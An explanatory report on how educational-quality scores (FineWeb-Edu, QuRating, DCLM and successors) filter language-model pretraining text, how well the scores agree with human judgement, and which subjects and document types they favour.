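# Educational-quality scores as filters for language-model training text: do they improve domain knowledge, and how do they fail?

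## What is an educational-quality score, and how does it filter a corpus?

An educational-quality score is a number, usually from 0 to 5, that rates how useful a piece of text would be for teaching. Language-model developers use these scores to choose which web pages to train their models on. They have a large language model rate a sample of pages against written criteria, then train a much smaller model to reproduce those ratings. They run the small model over billions of pages and discard those that score below a chosen threshold. Microsoft researchers tried this on computer code in 2023. The method spread after the AI company Hugging Face published a full recipe and the resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, in 2024.

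### Pretraining and web text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, its parameters (the model's internal numbers) start at random values. The training procedure then goes through an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, and at each step adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

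The large amounts of text used to train language models come mostly from the web. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 2007 and whose April 2024 crawl alone holds 2.7 billion of them. Much of this is menus, keyword lists, gibberish and copies of other pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) warn that such material can harm a model, but that overzealous filtering leaves too little text to train on. Their team at Hugging Face built a general corpus, FineWeb, from 96 crawls. They removed pages not in English, duplicates, and pages that broke simple mechanical rules. One rule drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in a punctuation mark. The filtered corpus contains 15 trillion tokens.

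Rules about punctuation can filter out junk, but they cannot distinguish a clear account of photosynthesis from a clear hotel review. To make that distinction, a developer needs a classifier, a program that gives each document a label or a score. The developer also needs a threshold, the lowest score at which a document stays in the corpus. The share of the corpus that stays is called the retention rate.

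Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a long web report on the same project, concedes that "high quality" has no good definition and that people cannot always recognize it by looking at a document. The team therefore judged text by how well models trained on it performed. They trained small models, of under two billion parameters, that differed only in their training text, and tested them on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects, and ARC consists of grade-school science questions. HellaSwag depends less on knowledge and requires the model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short everyday description.

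### From phi-1 to Phi-3

The idea of filtering for teaching value comes from *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes phi-1, a small Python-writing model built at Microsoft. The researchers found poor teaching material in the standard collections of code, such as fragments that made no sense without other files, long lists of settings, and algorithms buried in undocumented functions. They conjectured that a language model, like a human beginner, would learn little from such code, and argued that training text should have the qualities of a good textbook.

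"Textbooks Are All You Need" used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to rate about 100,000 code files for "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". A random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, learned to predict these ratings and was then applied to the whole collection of more than 35 million files. One file it rated high contained short functions for measuring the distance between vectors, while one it rated low did little except set a long row of variables to empty starting values. A model with 350 million parameters trained on the filtered files solved 17.7% of the problems in the HumanEval coding test. A model of the same size trained for much longer on the unfiltered files levelled off at 12.2%.

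Meta and Microsoft then did something similar with ordinary web text. For Llama 3, Meta gave the previous model, Llama 2, a description of its quality requirements, used it to label which web documents met them, and trained a small model, DistilRoberta, on those labels to score every document. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes web data "heavily filtered" by "educational level" to save a small model's capacity for reasoning. The result of one day's Premier League match, for example, might be worth keeping for a very large model, but it would take up that capacity in a small one. Such a filter therefore removes text that may be true and well written. Neither company released its filtered corpus, so outsiders could not examine what the filters had done.

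### The FineWeb-Edu recipe

Hugging Face's version is public from end to end. Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 pages at random from one FineWeb crawl of early 2024 and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model, rate each of them. (The web report puts the number at 500,000.) A model in this role is the annotator model. Its instructions contained the page and a rubric of five criteria, each worth one point. It had to justify its total in up to 100 words and then state it. In paraphrase, the points are these:

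1. The page contains some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertising surrounds it.
2. It covers matter that bears on education without following educational standards closely. It may be shallow, badly organised or mixed with other things.
3. A teacher could use it. It introduces key ideas from the school curriculum and hangs together, like the opening of a textbook or a simple tutorial, though it may be incomplete, stray from the subject or include ideas too hard for young pupils.
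4. It is very useful for teaching at a level no higher than grade school. It is clear throughout, resembles a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions, and has little in it that is off the subject.
5. It is outstanding for primary or grade school: carefully reasoned, easy to read, thorough, and free of anything non-educational or complicated.

An invented passage from the website of a baking shop shows how the points add up:

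> Why does bread rise? Yeast is a living thing, too small to see. It feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off a gas called carbon dioxide. The gas forms bubbles that stretch the dough. The oven's heat then kills the yeast and sets the bread, so the holes stay. Order our starter kit by Friday for free delivery!

The passage earns the first point because it has basic information about biology, despite the sales pitch. It earns the second because it touches on school science, though briefly and in the middle of an advertisement. A fair rater would probably grant the third, since the text explains a real idea from the curriculum in order and in plain words, and the rubric allows some stray material at this level. The fourth would be hard to justify because the passage is five sentences long rather than a chapter, has no exercises, and ends with an advertisement. The total is therefore 3. If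 a small experiment with sugar and warm water replaced the last line, a rater might well give the passage a 4.

The rubric has no criterion for accuracy. If the passage had wrongly named the gas as oxygen, it would have lost no points under the rubric, although the annotator model might have given it a lower score anyway.

Penedo and colleagues deliberately aimed the rubric at grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the annotator model would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts on arXiv, the site where scientists post their papers. This lowers the scores of pages that teach specialist knowledge. For example, a medical student needs to know that the dose of apixaban for a patient with atrial fibrillation should be halved if at least two of these hold: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a serum creatinine of at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre.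 Grade schools and middle schools don't teach this. Read literally, the rubric rules out the fourth and fifth points for a page of such sentences, and even the third depends on how generously the annotator model interprets "school curricula". Hugging Face says that a threshold of 3, rather than 4 or 5, lets some advanced pages through, but this leaves little room for text that would teach a model medicine or law.

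A model with sixty or seventy billion parameters is too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so a second, smaller model, the scorer, is used instead. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that selects text suitable for young schoolchildren, estimates that labelling FineWeb-Edu alone with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. At the same rate, labelling FineWeb, which is more than eleven times as large, would cost over half a billion dollars.

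FineWeb-Edu's scorer has two parts. The first is Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an existing model of 110 million parameters that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The second is a linear regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score(d) = w · e(d) + b

Here e(d) is the embedding of document d, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Penedo and colleagues froze the embedding model, leaving its main layers unchanged during training, and fitted the regression to 410,000 of the Llama ratings. This reduces the compute the scorer needs but limits what it can learn. If the embedding contains no information about a feature that led Llama to rate a page 4, no choice of weights can recover that feature. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) point out in *Is a Document Educational or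 Just Wikipedia-Style?* that the embedding model also takes in at most 512 tokens at a time. That is less than a printed page, so unless a long document is split into pieces, its score reflects only its opening.

The team used the other 50,000 ratings to pick the best version of the scorer. They then rounded its output to whole numbers and kept every page that scored 3 or more, so the real cutoff is a raw output of about 2.5. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion of them, or roughly 9%.

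Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance of benchmark results among those they tried, not because of anything in the rubric. Stricter thresholds improved results on knowledge questions but worsened them on tests like HellaSwag. The team also released a looser version with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens and is four times as large, although both versions use the same scores.

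Other developers have since changed nearly every part of this method. NVIDIA trained its *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* on the same pages as FineWeb-Edu's scorer, but with ratings from Mixtral 8x22B, and used it to help filter its Nemotron-CC corpus. For German web text, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reuses the original educational prompt with a newer Llama on 500,000 documents and keeps the threshold of 3. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for mobile phones whose developers used ratings from Mistral-Small-24B; their scorer put 53% of the corpus in the bottom band, as non-educational. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu* applies the method to PDF files in 69 languages, with ratings from Qwen3-235B. A 3 from one of these scorers may not mean the same as a 3 from another, so findings about FineWeb-Edu's filter do not automatically apply to the others.

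### Pairwise comparisons and reference sets

All the scorers so far learn from grades that an annotator model gives to one page at a time. Teachers who mark essays will know the weakness of this method, because keeping a standard steady from one essay to the next is harder than saying which of two is better.

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, built their filter on that observation. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo 250,000 pairs of text snippets and asked which had more educational value, for example through clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the replies, because a text's position tends to affect a language model's choice. They used the same method to compare writing style, facts and trivia, and the expertise a reader would need. Their trial of the method covered only ten documents and only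 writing style. They ranked the documents themselves and compared GPT-3.5's rankings with their own. Pairwise choices scored 0.79 and single ratings 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A heap of comparisons is not yet a score. To get one, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each text a number s such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice between the texts:

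P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

If the two numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to produce numbers that fit GPT-3.5's choices, then ran it over a corpus of 260 billion tokens. This took about five times as much computing per token as FineWeb-Edu's scorer, though their model processed long documents in full, segment by segment.

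Scores of this kind are purely relative. No value means "usable in a classroom", so there is no natural threshold, and Wettig and colleagues mostly did without one. They sampled documents at random, with each document's weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its score and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the score counts. When τ is close to zero, only the top documents are selected, and when it is very high, the score hardly matters. At τ = 2, the setting they favoured, a document that scores two points above another has 2.7 times its weight. They deliberately included some low-scoring text because the models they trained only on top-scoring documents did well on some tasks and badly on others.

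A reference-set classifier is trained to tell examples of text its makers like from a random sample of ordinary web text. It uses no rubric and doesn't query a language model. Older filters of this type used Wikipedia or books as the good examples. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a large comparison of filtering methods by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), instead used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These made up about half of the roughly 400,000 training documents, and the rest were random web text. The classifier, fastText, is very simple and relies on which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in a document. Li, Fang and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of documents.

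A high score from the DCLM classifier means that a page's wording resembles that of the chosen examples. Those examples contain many explanations, so the results may overlap with those of an educational filter, although educational value was not the stated aim. DCLM's top-10% rule keeps a tenth of the documents however good or bad the corpus is, whereas FineWeb-Edu keeps every document that scores at least 3, so it would keep a far larger share of a library than of a shopping site.

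Real pipelines mix these designs. For *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) at IBM trained a fastText classifier whose positive examples included 10,000 web pages that Mixtral had rated 4 or 5 for educational quality and 190,000 machine-written textbooks, stories and articles. They used it alongside the DCLM classifier. They also filtered less strictly, arguing that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each discard about 90% of their text and leave too little for the long first stage of training a large model.

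### Three separate claims

People who say that educational filtering "works" may mean any of three things:

- **Copying:** the scorer gives pages the same ratings that the annotator model would have given them.
- **Judgement:** the annotator model's ratings are right about which pages have educational value.
- **Learning:** a model that trains on pages with educational value ends up knowing more.

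The easiest thing to check is how well the scorer reproduces the annotator model's ratings, because a developer only has to set some of those ratings aside and compare them with the scorer's. Penedo and colleagues got an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 falls when the scorer keeps pages that the annotator model rated too low or drops pages that it rated high enough. They call this strong performance at identifying high-quality educational content, but they treated the ratings from Llama, their annotator model, as the truth, so the score doesn't measure whether Llama was right. Testing Llama's judgement requires people to rate the same pages, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that their human raters gave lower ratings than Llama did. Only training runs can show whether the filtered text helps models learn, and the models compared must differ only in their training text.

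The claims can also fail separately. A scorer might reproduce its annotator model's ratings perfectly, including a bias toward tidy, encyclopaedic prose. Or the ratings might measure teaching value poorly while the filtered corpus still produces better models, because the filter removes advertisements and spam. Only the third claim, that filtering produces better models, applies to the DCLM filter, which has no annotator model to copy and no rubric to apply. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking out good training text. If that holds generally, a filter could match teachers' judgements more closely without producing a better model.

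## How well do the scores agree with human judgement?

Whether the scorer copies the annotator model is a separate question from whether the annotator model judges as people do, and there is much less evidence on the second. Answering it requires people to grade web pages, and the studies that do this are small.

### How closely the scorer copies the annotator model

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% for FineWeb-Edu, but this measures only how well the scorer reproduces Llama's scores. If both gave a page of astrology a 4, the page would count as a success.

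F1 combines precision, the share of kept pages that deserved to be kept, with recall, the share of deserving pages that the filter kept. Suppose both are 82%, and Llama would give 80,000 pages in a million a score of 3 or more. The filter then keeps 65,600 of those pages and discards 14,400. It also keeps 14,400 pages that Llama would score below 3, so 18% of the filtered corpus should have been removed, even if all of Llama's scores are correct.

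This picture probably flatters the scorer. Hugging Face's model card for it gives results on 46,867 pages that the team held back from training, one row for each score that Llama gave:

| Llama's score | Pages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 26,512 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10,322 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3,407 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 807 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 125 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

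Overall, the scorer matches Llama's exact score on 71% of pages, whereas a program that always answered 1 would be right on 57%. Macro F1, the unweighted mean of the six rows' F1 scores, is only 0.50, in large part because of the bottom row: the scorer found about one of the 125 pages that Llama rated 5. This is roughly what one would expect from a regression, which keeps its average error low by predicting values near the most common scores. Pages rated 5 are too rare to pull its predictions upwards.

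Some of these errors don't affect a filter with a threshold of 3, because it still keeps a page that Llama rated 5 and the scorer rated 3. But the table also puts an upper limit on how well the scorer can do at that threshold. Llama rated 4,339 pages 3 or higher. The scorer gave a 3 to about 1,700 of the pages that Llama rated 3. Adding every page that Llama rated 4 or 5, and every page Llama rated 3 that the scorer could have rated 4 or 5, brings the total to only about 2,850. So recall at the threshold is at most about 66%, and the F1 score for kept pages is at most about 0.72.

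The published 82% is most likely an average of two F1 scores, one for kept pages and one for dropped pages. Dropped pages make up nine-tenths of the sample and are easy to classify correctly. According to the card's figures, the filter drops at least a third of the pages that Llama rated good enough.

Such an average can hide scoring errors. For example, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* tested FineWeb-Edu's English scorer on Portuguese pages that GPT-4o had rated.

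At the threshold of 3, that 2025 study reports a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.48. If these are averages over pages that should be kept and pages that should be dropped, a filter that dropped every page would get almost the same numbers, because its recall would be zero for the first group and 100% for the second. A new scorer, trained on GPT-4o's ratings of Portuguese text, reached 0.77.

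AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, had Qwen2.5-72B rate 100,000 Arabic pages and trained a scorer whose macro F1 was 0.48. They note that this nearly equals FineWeb-Edu's 0.50 with about a fifth of the ratings, and conclude that the method transfers well to Arabic. The method does seem to transfer, but the Arabic scorer seems to have the same difficulty telling neighbouring scores apart.

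AlOtaibi and colleagues also asked people to label 100 pages as high or low quality, but they used these labels only to test their reference-set classifiers. In one half of the sample, where almost all the pages were low quality, one classifier agreed with people on 94% of the pages but missed every high-quality one, so its F1 was zero.

### How people rate the same pages

In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (JQL), Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) tested annotator models against human ratings made with FineWeb-Edu's own rubric. They used 511 English pages that Llama had rated for FineWeb-Edu, with 100 pages for each score from 0 to 4 and the only 11 they had with a score of 5. Fifteen people rated the pages, with three people rating each page. The raters were colleagues from the researchers' laboratory, including some of the paper's authors, and most had degrees in computer science or a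 related field.

The raters needed training first, because in a pilot without it some misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric. The rubric's wording can be misread. A page earns its second point if it "addresses certain elements pertinent to education", a phrase that *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses in its prompt for other languages.

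After training, at least two of the three raters chose the same score for 78.5% of the pages. That would happen for only 44% of pages if they chose scores at random, so trained raters clearly apply the rubric with some consistency. The highest and lowest ratings were no more than two points apart for 86% of pages, but raters can be that close and still disagree about whether a filter should keep a page, as with ratings of 2, 3 and 4.

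Ali and colleagues then compared the models' ratings with the human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same items, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Scorers trained on ratings from Gemma, Mistral and Llama had correlations with the human ratings of about 0.69 to 0.74, averaged over 35 languages. On average, these scorers matched the human ratings slightly better than the large models did, partly because the scorers can give fractional scores such as 2.7, while the large models can give only whole numbers.

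Ali and colleagues prefer a ranking measure to F1 because F1 treats a 4 that should have been a 3 as no better than a 4 that should have been a 0, and it penalises a model that consistently rates too high. Gemma 3 27B ranked pages better than any other model they tested but did badly on F1, because its ratings tended to be a point above the human ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral gave ratings close to the human ones. With a fixed threshold of 3, Gemma would therefore keep many more pages than Llama from the same corpus. Ali and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the top-ranked pages, up to a fixed share of the corpus.

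Their correlations would probably be lower on ordinary web text, because pages of similar quality are harder to rank than pages that differ widely. The test set has about as many 4s as 1s, whereas in Hugging Face's random sample Llama gave a 1 to more than half the pages and a 4 or 5 to only 2%. The figure for 35 languages also rests on English judgements. Ali and colleagues used software to translate the 511 pages and kept the original human ratings, so no Estonian or Maltese readers, for example, graded the translations.

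The language of the instructions can matter too. When AlOtaibi and colleagues gave Qwen the rubric in Arabic instead of English, it rated the same 10,000 pages lower. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) tested a dozen models with instructions in English and in Romanian. They measured root-mean-square error, the typical miss in points, with large misses counted more heavily. Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 1.00 with English instructions and 1.48 with Romanian ones. Gemma 3 12B, the model they chose, did slightly better with Romanian instructions (0.96) than with English ones (1.02).

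Llama 3 70B, the model behind FineWeb-Edu, differed from the reference scores by 1.42 even with English instructions. An error of that size could move a page from 2 to 3 or from 4 to below the threshold. But the reference scores are weak evidence of human opinion. The test used only 100 texts and one student annotator, and for half of the texts Negoiță and colleagues kept the scores that FineWeb-Edu's scorer had given to the English originals. The test therefore partly measures agreement with a machine rather than a person.

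### Llama's generosity

The 2026 study by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz provides the most direct evidence that an annotator model rates documents too high. Master's students on a language-processing course used the FineWeb-Edu rubric to rate 100 documents, with three students rating each one. Their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's.

Subtracting 0.77 from every score on the web would be wrong, because the sample was not representative. To study how a Wikipedia-style rewrite affects a scorer, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked the documents whose scores the rewrite had changed most, so presentation has an unusually strong influence on these pages' scores. They then chose documents spread evenly over the model's scores, which gives the sample far more 4s and 5s than a random one would have. If each score includes some random error, the pages with the highest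 scores will include more overrated pages than underrated ones, and this alone would produce a gap.

Llama 3.3 70B showed no comparable shift on JQL's pages. The two studies used different versions of Llama, different pages and different raters, and JQL's raters had attended a training session. Any of these could explain the difference.

If an annotator model overrates pages, the effect on the filter depends on which pages it overrates. If Llama added 0.77 to every page's score, the ranking would stay the same and a developer could raise the threshold to compensate. If it added two points to tidy encyclopaedic pages and nothing to the rest, those pages would displace better ones in the corpus. An average over 100 documents can't distinguish between these cases.

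### When people agree more with the model than with each other

The human ratings used as the standard so far can also contain mistakes. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a web corpus labelled by the company Essential AI, includes a study that tests this. Three people labelled one half of a set of 1,150 documents, and three others labelled the other half. They recorded each document's subject, its type (such as a tutorial or a news article), the depth of its reasoning, and the level of education a reader would need, but not its educational value.

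Essential AI measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two people who agree on 70% of documents, when chance alone would produce 40%, have a kappa of 0.5. Among six people, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs. Between a person and one of two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. Each person agreed more with both models than with any other person. The two models agreed with each other most, with a kappa of 0.81.

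Human carelessness could produce this pattern. Suppose that each person mislabels a fifth of the documents, and that their errors are independent. Two people will both be right on only 64% of documents, while a judge who makes no errors will match each of them on 80%. If this explanation is correct, the models apply the same judgement as people with fewer careless errors, and a developer loses little by using them.

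However, the numbers would be the same if the models reproduced a mistake that most people share. High agreement between two models is also weak evidence that they are correct, because they learned from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. The study's results don't apply directly to FineWeb-Edu's scores, because whether a page is a tutorial is a more definite question than whether it would be useful in a classroom.

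Agreement depends heavily on the question, even among models. Essential AI compared DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o and Claude on 2,017 random documents. Kappa was 0.89 for education level but 0.60 for technical correctness, the lowest of the twelve labels. The people in the human study did not label technical correctness.

### Comparing pages instead of grading them

Wettig and colleagues base their argument for pairwise choices partly on a ten-document trial, in which pairwise choices scored 0.79 and single ratings scored 0.61. The scores are Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs.

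Ten documents make 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.79 means GPT-3.5 ordered about 40 of them as the researchers had, and 0.61 means about 36. Pairwise choices therefore matched the researchers on only about four more pairs than single ratings did, on writing style alone. The single ratings also used a plain scale from 1 to 10. Penedo and colleagues tried several formats for FineWeb-Edu and found that a rubric that adds up points worked best, so the GPT-3.5 trial didn't compare pairwise choices with the strongest form of grading.

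Wettig and colleagues tested GPT-3.5's judgements of educational value on 40 documents that plainly had it and 40 that plainly did not. The model chose the educational document in more than 97% of the 1,600 possible pairings. When the criterion was facts and trivia, the figure was 92%. Such a test can expose a prompt that doesn't work at all, but most of a filter's difficult decisions concern pages of middling educational value.

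*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) extends the pairwise method by splitting educational value into six criteria. GPT-4.1-mini compares two excerpts of up to 512 tokens on one criterion at a time. Three criteria concern the audience: general difficulty, suitability for primary school and suitability for secondary school. The other three are factual accuracy, how well the text holds a learner's interest, and pedagogical structure, such as clear sequencing and well-matched examples. A fairy tale can then score high on interest and low on accuracy, whereas FineWeb-Edu's rubric would combine the two in a single score.

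Garrod and colleagues also cut the number of model calls needed for the comparisons by a factor of 20. They used the probabilities that the model assigned to answering "A" or "B", whereas Wettig and colleagues had generated several answers to each question and averaged them. In a test on 500 samples, the two methods' results differed by less than 0.03 on average.

Their best scorer, built on a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, predicted 91.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's choices on unseen pairs. Like FineWeb-Edu's 82%, this figure measures how well a scorer reproduces another model's judgements. A more independent check used about 15,800 teaching materials already labelled by school level. The scores for difficulty and primary-school suitability correlated fairly well with those labels (0.62 and 0.64). This supports the audience criteria but provides little evidence of how well the scores track factual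 accuracy, which GPT-4.1-mini had to judge from the excerpts alone.

The six scores correlate surprisingly weakly with FineWeb-Edu's, from 0.04 for holding a learner's interest to 0.33 for secondary-school suitability. Together they account for about 23% of the variation in FineWeb-Edu's score. The correlations are low partly because Garrod and colleagues used a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, from which the filter had already removed everything scoring below 3, and correlations shrink when one of the two measures has little room to vary. They are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the two methods define "educational" differently.

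### Agreement and learning

All these figures compare ratings with other ratings, and a page that people rate highly is not necessarily useful in training. Raters judge each page alone, but a page's value in training depends on what else is in the corpus. Teachers might all give a clear lesson on fractions a 5, but another such lesson adds little to a corpus that already has ten thousand. They might give a dull table of drug interactions a 1 even though it contains facts that appear nowhere else in the corpus.

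The learner is also different. The rubric rewards text that is easy for a child to follow, but a language model in pretraining sees far more text than any pupil and doesn't get bored. Whether worked examples and gentle sequencing help a model as they help a pupil has to be tested directly, because more grades from teachers won't show it.

Close agreement with human judgement does not guarantee that a score will improve results on test tasks. When Wettig and colleagues compared pairs of texts for writing style, GPT-3.5 agreed with their judgement on more than 97% of the clear-cut pairs and most of the 45 closer ones. Models trained on text that their scorer rated high for style predicted held-out text better than models trained on any other selection, but showed no substantial improvement on the test tasks.

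## Which subjects and kinds of document score high?

The same threshold removes very different shares of different kinds of text. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps 8 or 9% of the general web text in FineWeb at a threshold of 3, and about 36% at a threshold of 2. Most paragraphs in an archive of medical research papers score 4 under a similar rubric. A filter that keeps more of one subject than of another changes the mix of subjects in the training data, whether or not the developer intended it.

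### Subjects on the general web

Most web pages score low. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran FineWeb-Edu's scorer over 100,000 random FineWeb pages, the mean score was 1.19. Few pages reach 3, but pages on some subjects do so far more often than others.

Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 documents from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. They grouped documents with similar embeddings and had Llama 3.1 70B name the 100 densest groups. Education and teaching took up a much larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, as did history, culture and politics. Business, finance and law took up a smaller share, as did film and theatre, and travel and real estate. Because business, finance and law form a single group, the comparison doesn't show whether the filter removed company brochures, court judgments or both.

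Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 20,000 FineWeb pages from each of 26 subject areas, so that large subjects would not dominate the sample. Science scored among the highest, and some subjects were clearly over-represented at thresholds of 3 and 4. They warn that this can become a fault if a developer cares about a low-scoring subject, though they don't consider it one in itself.

The shift also affects which kinds of text a model predicts well. Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on each corpus predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu models were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the FineWeb models were better at predicting Reddit, 4chan and broad web crawls. The result for academic papers is a little surprising, because the team had aimed its rubric at grade school so that technical pages would not score too high. The rubric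 may have lowered the scores of research papers relative to school lessons but still left them well above the average web page.

The rubric alone doesn't determine which subjects gain. Negoiță and colleagues compared the subjects in their Romanian corpus with those in the English one. Food and dining made up a similar share of both corpora before filtering, but its share grew under the Romanian scorer and shrank under the English one. The annotator models differed (the Romanian one was Gemma 3 12B), and the food pages may differ between the languages too. Recipes are also hard to score with this rubric, because they give clear step-by-step instructions for something few schools teach.

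Negoiță and colleagues also estimated how much schooling a reader would need for each page, and put over 80% of the Romanian web text at primary- or middle-school level and only about 1% above high school. The filter removed most of the preschool and primary-school text, even though it used a grade-school rubric, and the remaining corpus was harder than the original. Most simple web pages are probably simple because they say little, like a product listing or a birthday greeting.

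### Scientific and medical text

Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025), in *Biomed-Enriched*, applied the method to PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They split about 4.5 million articles into 133 million paragraphs and had Llama 3.1 70B rate 400,000 of them from 1 to 5. Their rubric keeps most of FineWeb-Edu's wording but is about teaching biomedical science at college level. Llama also labeled each paragraph's type and field in the same reply. They then trained a small model to reproduce all three labels and applied it to the whole archive.

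The mean score was 3.48 and the median was 4. The share of paragraphs with a score of 4 varied by type and field:

| Paragraphs | Share scoring 4 |
|---|---|
| **By type** | |
| Review | 86.9% |
| Study | 78.7% |
| Clinical case | 57.0% |
| **By field** | |
| Biomedical | 75.3% |
| Clinical | 44.0% |
| Other | 2.1% |

Biomedical text covers the science, while clinical text covers patient care, including case reports, trials and treatment guidelines. "Other" text, such as a funding statement, mentions medicine without giving any real medical or scientific information. Touchent and colleagues say the 2.1% figure validates leaving such text out. But their instructions define this category by its lack of substance, and the same model assigned both the category and the score in one reply, so the definition almost guarantees a low score.

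Scores bunched this tightly make a weak filter, because they can help a developer choose between two documents only if the documents score differently. Since 86.9% of review paragraphs scored 4, the chance that two picked at random both scored 4 is about 76%. For two random web pages that Llama rated for FineWeb-Edu, the chance of a tie at any score is about 39%. The small model can still rank paragraphs that Llama tied, because its scores are fractional. But the ratings it learned from contain no information about which of two 4s is better, and its typical error is about half a point.

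A threshold of 3 keeps only a small, high-scoring share of web text, but in PubMed Central it removes only the lowest-scoring paragraphs. If 5s are rare, the average paragraph there scores about 0.52 points below 4. Every paragraph under the threshold scores at least two points below 4, so such paragraphs can't make up much more than a quarter of the archive. Touchent and colleagues take the high scores as support for filtering. The filter discards little text, but it can't reliably pick out the best tenth of the archive, which is roughly what FineWeb-Edu's filter is meant to do with the web.

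Lenient scoring by Llama may explain part of the bunching. The rubric's fourth point describes something like a textbook chapter, including exercises and solutions. Research papers rarely contain exercises, so Llama can't have applied this point literally, and it may give a 4 to almost any fluent scientific prose. Touchent and colleagues report no human ratings that could confirm or rule this out.

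Medical text from the open web is more varied. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, collected French health documents from three of Hugging Face's corpora and scored them from 0 to 5:

| Source | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 6.1% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| PDFs | 2.9% | 24.2% | 20.7% | 16.2% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
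| Wikipedia | 1.1% | 18.5% | 15.2% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 20.5% |

Among Wikipedia pages, 47% score 4 or 5. Only 36% of PDFs score that high, and their most common score is 1. Huang and colleagues say that both kinds of document concentrate at 4 and 5, which is a fair description of Wikipedia but less accurate for PDFs.

Only 31% of the web pages score at least 3, but they contain over half of the words, so they must be at least 2.2 times as long on average as the lower-scoring pages. The Romanian corpus shows the same pattern, with documents that score at least 2 averaging about 1,700 tokens and those that score at least 4 averaging about 2,700. A filter can therefore look much stricter when retention is measured in documents rather than words.

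Huang and colleagues found that over half the words in their health pages scored high, compared with 8% for the general web, and concluded that selecting health pages already raises quality. That may be true, but they also used a different rubric. Theirs gives points for usable health information, precise medical terms, clear structure and expert guidance, with no upper limit on difficulty. A detailed page on drug doses could score 5 under this rubric but would score lower under FineWeb-Edu's because it is too advanced for grade school.

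Changing the rubric alone can change scores substantially. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) compares two rubrics applied by the same annotator model. Under the grade-school rubric, a threshold of 1.5 removed 93.5% of the PDF corpus. Under a broader rubric, which gives academic articles a 4 and advanced research a 5, a threshold of 3.5 removed only 80.3%. At least 13% of the corpus must therefore have scored 3.5 or more under the broad rubric and less than 1.5 under the school one.

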